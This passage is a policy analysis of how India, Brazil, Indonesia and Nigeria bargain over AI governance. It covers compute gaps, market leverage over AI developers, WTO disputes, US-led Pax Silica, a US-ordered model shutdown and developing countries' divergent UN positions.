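The four countries are further behind in computing power. Only about a tenth of large-scale AI computing power lies outside the United States and China, and the four share it with Europe, Japan, the Gulf and everyone else. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that India is aiming for 100,000 AI chips by the end of 2026. The American company xAI had about twice that many at one site in 2025. The collection recommends that India look for bottlenecks in the supply chain, such as packaging and testing processors, instead of trying to own the whole chain. That might give India something foreign companies need, which a publicly funded data centre full of Nvidia chips would not.

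### The growth figures from Bletchley

At Bletchley, Rajeev Chandrasekhar used the growth of India's digital economy to show how much AI mattered to the country. According to iGlobal News' *India sees AI through prism of openness, safety & trust*, the digital economy had grown from 4–5 percent of GDP to 11 percent in nine years, and the target was 20 percent by 2025–26. He said that India's innovation economy was growing two and a half to three times as fast as the non-digital part of GDP. India Seatrade News' *Digital economy to contribute over 20% of India’s GDP by 2026* reported that he also forecast at a G20 event that the digital economy would exceed 20 percent of GDP by 2026.

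India missed the target by a wide margin. In March 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at its IT ministry, put the digital economy's share of GDP at about 13 percent and expected it to reach nearly 20 percent by 2030 (Rediff's *Digital Economy to Contribute 20% to India's GDP by 2030* (2026)), about four years later than originally planned.

The target was out of reach even on Chandrasekhar's own figures. If, before adjusting for inflation, the digital economy had grown by 30 percent a year and the rest of the economy by 10 percent, which is close to India's usual pace, the digital share would have risen from 11 percent in 2022–23 to about 17 percent three years later. Krishnan's forecast is more plausible. He said the digital economy was growing twice as fast as the economy as a whole, and at that rate its share would rise from 13 percent to about 18 percent after four years and 20 percent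 after five.

Krishnan's figure of 11 percent was about right. The ministry later estimated 11.74 percent for 2022–23 and projected 13.42 percent for 2024–25, according to IndBiz's *India’s digital economy to outpace national growth by 2030*. The starting point of 4 to 5 percent is more doubtful, because *Measuring India’s Digital Economy*, published by India's central bank, cites a 2019 estimate of around 6.7 percent for 2011–12 to 2017–18. Different definitions may explain some of the discrepancy. The ministry's estimate includes the digital share of older industries such as banking and education (Digital Terminal's *MeitY’s New Report Highlights Digital Economy’s Role in India’s Economic Growth*), while Krishnan spoke of information technology, related services and electronics.

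None of these percentages measures bargaining power very well. Much of India's digital economy consists of software and services that Indian companies sell abroad, above all to Americans, and the United States could threaten those sales in a dispute.

### When a market can export its rules

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's habit of setting rules that companies then follow worldwide. She gave five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to regulate, the willingness to be strict, targets that cannot move away, and products that companies prefer not to vary by country. The EU meets most of these conditions with its AI Act, at least for frontier models, while India meets fewer.

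The bargaining power a market gets from its size depends on how much revenue a company would lose by leaving. The EU has about 450 million mostly well-off people and roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. India has three times as many people but about a fifth of the EU's output.

The EU also has a regulator that can enforce its AI rules. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them for severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in either group up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover. India has an AI safety institute, but no general AI law for it to apply. But its government can shut companies out, as it did in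 June 2020 when it banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps within weeks of a deadly border clash.

The European Union has become less willing to regulate AI. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. The duties for frontier models had already started. The same package would put more of the oversight in one office, as Singh and colleagues describe.

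India gave way faster. On 1 March 2024 its IT ministry told large platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indians. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. In April 2025 India abolished its tax on foreign companies' online advertising, while the United States was threatening tariffs. Its AI guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and favour innovation over restraint.

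A company cannot easily escape a rule that applies wherever it sells its product, because its customers cannot easily move. Both the EU and India have this advantage. But investors can move, and India wants them badly. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment around the New Delhi summit, according to Singh and colleagues, and most of it could still go elsewhere. A company can also leave a market, and it loses less by leaving if most of its customers there pay nothing.

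Whether a large market's rule changes what a developer does elsewhere depends on what the rule covers. A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it in many countries, so it cannot easily keep separate training records for Europe and Brazil. If a European test finds a dangerous flaw, the developer will probably fix it for everyone. But it can delay a model's release in one region or switch off a feature there, as Meta did in the EU.

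India may have found a rule that companies would find hard to apply only in India. At the New Delhi summit, thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, voluntarily committed to better testing of their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. A model that handles Hindi or Bengali more safely will do so in London and Dubai too. Companies also give up little by agreeing, since they want Indian customers anyway.

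Rules can also spread when other governments copy them. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI by risk, much as the EU does. Copying has drawbacks for the countries that do it. Abhivardhan and Panda (2026), in *Chips, Code, and Control*, argue that the expense of complying with EU technology rules favoured large American platforms, which could afford the lawyers, and did not necessarily help European start-ups. They want India to promote shared technical standards instead. They also note that foreign platforms can change their terms or cut off access, so the country with the users may have more to lose from a dispute than the company does.

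### The price of entry

Appfigures' *ChatGPT at 3* (2026) estimates that users worldwide spent $301 million on the ChatGPT app in April 2026. A developer that earned this much every month would make about $3.6 billion a year. If India supplied 1 percent of that, as it does for AI apps in general, the developer would have about $36 million a year at risk there.

Suppose India sets a condition for entering its market. As in the example of the coalition's ban, the developer releases four models a year, each adds 10 percent to its revenue, and testing takes four weeks. These figures, the $2 million cost of each test, and the costs of storing data and running models in India are all assumptions.

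| India's demand | Yearly cost to the developer | Share of Indian revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Test each model before its release in India | $9 million | 25 percent |
| Test each model before its release anywhere | $119 million | 330 percent |
| Store Indian users' data in India | $10 million | 28 percent |
| Run the models for Indian users on chips in India | $100 million | 280 percent |

The developer would accept the first and third demands and refuse the others. India could therefore protect its own users, who would get each model four weeks late, but it could not delay a release in the rest of the world. A market that supplied a fifth of the developer's revenue, or about $720 million, could get the developer to accept any of the four demands.

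The developer might accept more if it expected its Indian revenue to grow. If that revenue doubled every year, it would exceed the cost of a worldwide delay in less than two years. But the example leaves out the cost of serving people who pay nothing. If that cost is more than $36 million, leaving India would save the developer money in the short run. Business customers would give the developer more reason to stay, because they pay more and are harder to win back.

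India has made such a demand before, and it worked. In April 2018 its central bank gave payment companies six months to store Indian payment data only in India. Mastercard had not satisfied the bank by July 2021, so the bank barred it from signing up new customers. The bank lifted the ban in June 2022, after Mastercard complied. Card payments were already a valuable business in India, and the bank had shown that it would accept some disruption. But a company can store one country's data separately without changing anything elsewhere, so Mastercard's compliance did not make India's rule a world standard.

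### Customs duties on downloads

India has used its position among governments in trade talks. Since 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloads, streaming and cloud services, and they renewed this moratorium at each ministerial conference. India had long wanted it to end. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) explains that developing countries saw ending it as a chance to raise revenue, keep their policy options open and depend less on foreign digital companies.

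At the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026, the United States asked for a permanent moratorium. India arrived opposed to any renewal, but on 27 March it offered not to block a two-year extension. In return, it wanted members to keep a separate investment agreement out of the WTO's rules and possibly make concessions on agriculture and reform, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Digital divide splits another WTO ministerial*.

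India never had to honor the offer. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking an extension of the moratorium to the end of 2030, which the other 164 members had accepted. Down To Earth partly blames the United States, because it refused an extension of about two years that Brazil would have accepted. The moratorium lapsed, and the WTO's General Council still made no decision when it met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

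India thus got the freedom to tax downloads that it had wanted for years, mainly because two other WTO members refused to give way. Its billion internet users made little difference, because the WTO decides by consensus and Türkiye, with fewer than a tenth as many people online, had the same veto. The result may also matter less than it seems, because the United States has already obtained promises from dozens of countries not to tax American transmissions and has invited all its trading partners to sign a separate agreement outside the WTO.

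### The subgroup India blocked

A subgroup of WTO members has written an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which trade specialists call plurilateral because only some members take part. The participants need every member's consent to add it to the WTO's rules, and India is among those that have refused.

The participants went ahead anyway, and in March 2026 they announced interim arrangements for using the agreement among themselves. The WTO's director-general agreed to hold the official ratifications. In July there were 67 participants, about 40 percent of the WTO's membership, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). India asked what legal basis the arrangements had without consensus, and warned of a precedent with "fundamental ramifications". Pakistan said it objected only to the use of WTO staff and institutions to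 run the deal, not to its content. The United States insisted that the deal was not a WTO agreement. The coordinators sent written replies in September.

India's veto has kept the deal out of the WTO's rules, but 67 members are using it anyway, and the veto has not given India any say over the text. If the deal's rules become normal practice in digital trade, Indian companies will face them abroad whether or not India signs.

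The investment agreement puts India in a more awkward position. China leads the initiative, and 131 WTO members support it, including 94 developing countries. India says investment is outside the WTO's mandate. It may be right about the law, but it can't easily claim to defend developing countries by opposing a deal that so many of them want.

Mehta (2026), in *India's WTO Paradox*, finds India's wariness of subgroups at the WTO hard to reconcile with its enthusiasm for small groups elsewhere. India belongs to the Quad, I2U2 and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies), and has signed trade deals with Britain, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. He thinks India accepts these arrangements because it keeps control, either by negotiating the terms itself or by avoiding binding penalties. At the WTO, it fears that subgroups will weaken the special treatment that developing countries get.

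Chandrasekhar's call for a coalition of nations has the same tension, because the e-commerce group is such a coalition and is much larger than the 28 countries at Bletchley. India can consistently answer that a coalition may make rules for itself but should not use a universal body's name and staff without everyone's consent. But this position means that India's support for coalitions depends a good deal on whether it is a member and where they meet.

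India has started to set out what it would accept. It circulated principles for safeguards on 16 September 2026, days after a BRICS summit called for "appropriate pathways" to bring plurilateral deals into the WTO. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or mainly wants to look more cooperative. The principles leave the actual safeguards for later negotiation, which could take years.

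According to Mehta, India wants subgroups to stay open to newcomers, protect countries that do not take part, and respect most-favoured-nation treatment, the WTO rule that a trade concession to one member must go to all. If India asked for the same in AI, a coalition could not reserve early access to models or cheaper chips for its members. This would protect India from any coalition that left it out. But a coalition that India joined would have nothing to withhold from countries outside it, and would need another way to make them follow its rules.

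## What India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria gain and lose under each arrangement

India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria are large digital markets, and their governments want similar things from AI governance: access to foreign models and chips, freedom to make their own rules, low compliance costs and a say in what other countries decide. No arrangement provides all of these, and the four governments have made different trade-offs.

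| Arrangement | Access to models and chips | Freedom to make domestic rules | Cost of compliance | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two powers | Whatever Washington and Beijing allow | Untouched on paper | None directly | None |
| Small group, including one-to-one deals with the United States | Better for members, but the leading country can withdraw it | Partly traded away | Security conditions, and perhaps dearer equipment | Direct for members, none for outsiders |
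| Broad coalition | Good only if a leading country belongs | Narrowed by common standards | Moderate, and lower if members share tests | One seat among dozens |
| Universal body | Training and advice, few chips | Almost untouched | Very low | One vote each |

The two-power row reflects the agreement that the United States and China announced in September 2026. It places no obligations on India or Brazil, but it also gives them no seat and no promise of a warning. The danger for them, shown in the access column, is that the two governments could agree to end the release of open weights.

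### Access, and what India lost in June

India has had better access than Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria to Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model for finding software flaws. In early June 2026 Anthropic extended the model to about 150 more organisations. Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026) repeated a Financial Times list of the countries involved, which included India but not the other three. The list may be incomplete, because it has only 14 names and Anthropic did not name the countries. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a few public and private Indian organisations got the model. Each new organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

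Days later, a US order made Anthropic switch off two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. India accounts for 5.8 percent of Claude.ai use, more than any country except the United States, according to The Wire's *Days After Reports of 'Allowing' India, US Govt Asks Anthropic to Suspend*. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest exporter of software services, had announced it would train 50,000 employees on Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* described that deal as "in limbo".

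The practical damage was probably modest. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few Indian companies could have built much on it, and Anthropic's older models kept working. But joining Pax Silica did not help India, whose users lost Fable 5 for the same length of time as users in Brazil and Nigeria.

S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry raised the matter in Washington while the models were still off. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said in *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), an ANI report. He left with what he called an understanding that trusted partners would keep their access, but the report mentions no written guarantee. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) quotes him as saying on 13 July that India was still negotiating for Mythos and that US export restrictions remained a hurdle. Meanwhile, the government's computer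 emergency team was testing software with other models, which officials thought had 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capabilities.

Krishnan's statement is hard to reconcile with the reports that Indian public bodies already had the model. He may have meant the newer Mythos 5, or the emergency team may not have been one of the bodies with access.

The cut-off strengthened calls for India to build its own AI. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, proposed a fund of 500 billion rupees a year, nearly five times the budget of the government's existing AI programme. Sridhar Vembu, who founded the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models, including Chinese ones. Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* reports that the government began work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

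India nevertheless moved closer to the United States. In November it signed the San Francisco Declaration, in which partners in the US-led Pax Silica initiative aim to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection (Business Standard's *India signs US-led Pax Silica declaration to secure AI supply chains* (2026)). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, is due to visit India to advance it, according to Hindustan Times' *US Under Secretary Helberg to visit India to advance Pax Silica* (2026).

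These choices are less contradictory than they look, because India needs foreign chips for any domestic programme it starts now. Bhandari (2026) points out in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that even India's publicly subsidised computing runs on Nvidia and Google processors. Writing just after India signed, he expected it to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, lists India's engineers, data and large market as reasons for the United States to want it in Pax Silica. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria also have large markets, but none was among the 24 signatories that Business Standard listed in November.

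### Freedom to make domestic rules

Indonesia gave up some of its freedom to set digital policy in exchange for a lower US tariff. In July 2025, after President Trump had threatened a tariff of 32 percent, Indonesia accepted 19 percent and made several digital promises in a joint framework with the United States. It would recognise that the United States protects personal data adequately, so companies could send Indonesians' data there. It would delete its tariff categories for "intangible products" such as software downloads. It would also unconditionally support a permanent WTO ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions.

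The second promise cost Indonesia no revenue at the time, because it had set the rate for those products at zero, but the country gave up the option of taxing them later. The promise on data matters more for AI. Storing users' data locally is one of the few demands a foreign developer would probably accept from a middle-income country, and Indonesia will find it harder to make that demand after promising to let the data leave.

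The two governments signed the full agreement on 19 February 2026. The next day the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had put Indonesia under pressure. The deal may still have been worth something, because Washington has other legal ways to impose tariffs. But Indonesia had made lasting concessions in return for relief from tariffs that turned out to be unlawful.

Indonesia did keep its power to block a service. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. It restored access about three weeks later, after the company promised changes.

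India has made a vaguer promise about regulation. In February 2026 it signed an AI Opportunity Partnership with the United States alongside Pax Silica. According to Lokmat Times' *Aim to champion pro-growth regulatory environment that fosters AI innovation*, Helberg said both sides pledged to "adopt and mainstream" regulatory regimes that advance innovation and investment. The version that 35 countries signed in June is softer: signatories only "support the adoption" of such policies, according to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. NDTV's *India, US Unveil Ambitious AI Pact To Shape Global Tech Order* reported that the India-US statement also describes failing to lead in AI as a greater danger to democracies than rapid progress.

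India gave up little by making the pledge, since its own guidelines already favoured light rules. A later Indian government that wanted a strict law could find the pledge awkward, because American companies would quote it. The White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) sets out a framework for an interim trade deal and leaves further market-access commitments to a larger agreement.

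Brazil has tried to keep more control. In December 2024, its Senate passed an AI bill that would give people affected by high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, a right to an explanation and to human review. Developers would have to pay for copyrighted works they use in training. Fines could reach 50 million reais, or about $9 million, per violation, which is small for a frontier developer that the EU could fine 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The bill then went to the lower house, which also had to approve it before it could become law.

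Rules of this kind can provoke retaliation even when they concern older technology. In July 2025 the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered Pix, the country's public payment system, and its treatment of American social media companies. A small group led by the United States would probably press Brazil to drop the payments for training data, while a universal body would not.

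That helps to explain Brazil's positions in BRICS. Under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, calling for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, respect for each country's laws, and access and training for developing countries. The statement isn't binding, and it had to suit member governments with very different domestic rules, including those of China, India and Indonesia. Brazil and Indonesia have since signed the agreement for China's new AI organisation. Neither the statement nor the agreement is known to require any change to Brazilian law, and neither guarantees Brazil any chips.

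### What compliance costs

Joining an American-led group may raise a country's equipment costs rather than change its laws. Bhandari notes that Indian firms may prefer low-cost hardware from Chinese vendors. If the protected list under the San Francisco Declaration leads members to exclude those vendors, Indian data centres will pay more. Business Standard reports no obligation to exclude them so far, and Bhandari expects India to decide for itself, as it did when it kept Huawei out of its telecoms networks.

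Testing models also costs money, and India debated for some time whether to set up a national safety institute to do it. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024) describes the two sides. Supporters thought an institute would supply skills the government lacked and stop rich countries from writing the world's testing standards alone. Sceptics in industry and the ministries feared another regulator, and asked whether India was considering the idea only because Western governments wanted it to. Chaudhuri favoured a looser body, based at a university or a technology hub, where engineers from Kenya or Nauru could work alongside Indians and Germans.

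In January 2025 the Indian government announced an institute close to that suggestion. It works through universities and other partners and has no power to regulate. This keeps costs down for Indian companies and should build some expertise. However, India has stayed outside the international network of testing institutes, which includes Kenya, a much smaller economy. India is therefore paying to develop some of the skills without having a say in the network's shared methods.

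Under a broad coalition, costs would depend on whether members accept one another's tests. At a New Delhi summit panel recorded in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), a policy specialist from the Canadian developer Cohere wanted governments to coordinate their purchasing rules because complying country by country is expensive. Coordination would benefit her company, as well as governments that cannot afford their own evaluators.

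### Whether India still holds its Bletchley view

In 2023 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then an Indian minister, wanted a coalition of nations, rather than one or two countries, to shape technology and the institutions that regulate it. He left the government in 2024, and Indian officials have since emphasized other priorities.

As host of the New Delhi summit, India wanted to move the discussion towards farmers, patients and public services. The Permanent Mission of India to the UN argued beforehand that emerging and developing economies would account for most future users of AI, so their needs must shape it. It called holding the summit in the Global South "not symbolic" but "substantive". India chose the agenda and circulated the text, which gave it about as much influence as a country can have. It used that influence to get many endorsements for voluntary measures.

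India has both praised and criticised the UN. Its mission told other members that there could be "no better framework multilaterally" for closing the gap in AI. But in September 2025 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, called the UN gridlocked and "in a state of crisis", according to UN News (2025). Both statements may be sincere, since a government can value the UN for spreading skills and computing power while doubting that it can make difficult decisions.

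The clearest change is in how India talks about rules. At the Security Council in September 2025, George recalled Prime Minister Modi's call for governance and standards that uphold shared values, address risks and account for interdependence across borders (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*). A year later, Jaishankar told the General Assembly that India believed in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" with its own models and its own plans for using them (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). India also did not join the 20 countries that called for control of frontier models that month.

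Chandrasekhar's objection at Bletchley to one or two countries deciding for everyone fits Jaishankar's position well. His wish for a coalition to run the institutions that regulate technology fits less well, because a coalition that sets common tests limits what each member can choose. India still joins coalitions, but mostly for chips, minerals and investment. It seems to still oppose one or two countries deciding for everyone, but to have lost interest in much of the shared regulation Chandrasekhar wanted.

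### Developing countries do not agree about frontier AI

Three days after the September call, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said in his country's statement, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but stressed its potential benefits for health, education and farming. He did not name the call, so he may have been responding to more general worry about AI that month. Nigeria had signed the 2024 Seoul text, which warned of AI-assisted weapons and loss of human control.

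Nigeria is also willing to regulate technology companies. In July 2024 its consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million over its handling of Nigerians' data. Meta warned that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. But Nigeria seems to resist the idea that poor countries should put rare and severe dangers ahead of uses of AI they need now.

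Kenya and South Africa signed the September call for mandatory testing. No company in either country or in Nigeria could train a frontier model, so the rules would cost their developers almost nothing, and economic interests do not explain the disagreement very well. Kenya's place in the testing network may have made the call look more like an opportunity than a threat. South Africa linked the subject to bargaining power. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, told the UN that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules and connected this to the continent's critical minerals.

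Pakistan took a position between these. Its deputy prime minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said that his government took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He worried that a few countries or companies would use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

The events of June make this a reasonable fear. The US government restricted two models on security grounds, and the first organisations to regain access to one of them were American. But a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is as dangerous in a poor country as in a rich one, and refusing to share it would be justified whatever the motive. Pakistan's concern applies most strongly to rules that limit what developers sell or publish but let them keep building stronger models for themselves. If the leading companies also stopped building, poorer countries would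 have time to narrow the gap.

Argentina's President Javier Milei rejected the premise, promising not to regulate pre-emptively and offering limited liability to companies that operate AI agents. A "developing-country position" on frontier AI would have to represent him, Dar, Lamola and Shettima, and it could probably contain little beyond a request for more access.

### What 327 documents from four forums show

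*Pragmatic pluralism*, a Cambridge study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), found much more agreement. It used 327 policy documents and press releases from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (the Asia-Pacific economic forum), 85 from ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model first sorted the material by theme. The researchers then checked quotations and developed the themes by hand, and mapped how the themes were connected.

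All four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, including education and skills, work, gender equality, climate policy and digital transformation, but they often proposed different means. To reduce bias in AI, for instance, APEC favoured trials under a regulator's supervision, ASEAN wanted safeguards before deployment, the African Union promised to close the social gaps behind the bias, and the G20 asked for more varied training data. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning that different tools can do the same job. They conclude that countries can cooperate without identical laws, and that most of the world is rejecting a choice between American and Chinese models of governance.

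The counts also show that these forums talk less about AI risks. "AI risks" was among the 15 most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20, but not for APEC or ASEAN. Even in the African Union, it came up 19 times, compared with 66 for digital transformation. This fits with the UN's AI talks in 2026, where governments put capacity-building first.

The study is good evidence of what officials were willing to write together, but weaker evidence of what their governments do. Themes as broad as digital transformation would appear in almost any economic communiqué, so sharing them does not require much agreement. The claim that different tools achieve the same outcome is based only on descriptions of the tools. Nobody measured whether an APEC trial and an ASEAN safeguard reduce bias, or whether they reduce it equally.

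Indonesia shows how far a government can depart from the positions of the forums it belongs to. Turobov and colleagues place ASEAN with the African Union among those that want to protect data and keep local control of it. A few months after the period they studied, Indonesia promised the United States, under threat of a tariff, to make it easier to send personal data abroad. No joint declaration would reveal that pressure or the choice Indonesia made under it.

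The choice of forums matters too. The study says its "global majority" represents 62 percent of the world's economic output, but that is APEC's share, and two APEC members, the United States and China, produce about two-thirds of APEC's output. India and Brazil belong to only one of the four forums, the G20. Nigeria is in the African Union, with 54 other states whose views it may not share.

### Who speaks for smaller countries

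Large developing countries often present their demands as those of the developing world. *India’s opportunity as a Rule-Shaper on Artificial Intelligence*, published in India's World, proposes that India lead a middle path between safety-centred rules and state control, one that would appeal to "the largest section of humanity". That may be right by population, but it is doubtful by number of states, because most developing countries are very different from India.

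The plainest difference between large and small countries is cost per person. Suppose a basic testing institute costs $10 million a year, whatever the size of the country. That is less than one cent per person in India, about four cents in Nigeria and about $35 in Barbados, which has some 280,000 people. India can afford to make its own rules, but Barbados would be much better off sharing an institute with its neighbours or relying on a test that another government has run.

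Under separate national rules, a small country could also lose access to AI models. If Barbados required its own test, at a cost of $2 million per model, a developer would probably stop selling there. If India made the same demand, the developer would at least negotiate. Jaishankar spoke of each nation developing its own models, which is realistic for India but much less so for a small island.

Statements at the UN reflect this. Barbados asked for a say in the rules. Bangladesh, populous but much poorer than Brazil, asked for technology transfer and affordable access. DR Congo backed a capacity-building fund and drew attention to its cobalt, which gives it bargaining power that many small states lack.

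India may also become a supplier to these countries, which would give it different interests from theirs. Abhivardhan and Panda recommend that India export its own AI across the Global South as shared public technology, and see its coastal data centres as a neutral alternative for neighbouring states. A smaller country might welcome a third option besides American and Chinese providers. But it would still depend on a larger power for its AI, and would want protection against India abruptly cutting off access, just as India wants protection against the United States doing so.

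Pooling resources would solve some of these problems. At the New Delhi panel, Bella Wilkinson of Chatham House called global consensus on governing AI "a no-go" and suggested that countries short of resources share computing power and agree on some common rules. Rajesh Nambiar, who heads India's software industry association, added that many developing countries lack not only chips but also reliable electricity and usable public data. Shared chips would need to be in a country that has the electricity and data, and that country could switch them off.

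The interests of large and small countries sometimes coincide. When India and China held out in the ozone talks, members created a fund to win them over, and it paid for factories across the developing world. At the WTO, however, India is holding up an investment agreement that 94 developing countries support. India acted for its own reasons in both cases. Smaller countries gained from the ozone dispute because the fund was open to them too and developing countries held half the votes on its board. In AI talks, they would have reason to ask for similar access and voting power before letting India or Brazil negotiate for them.
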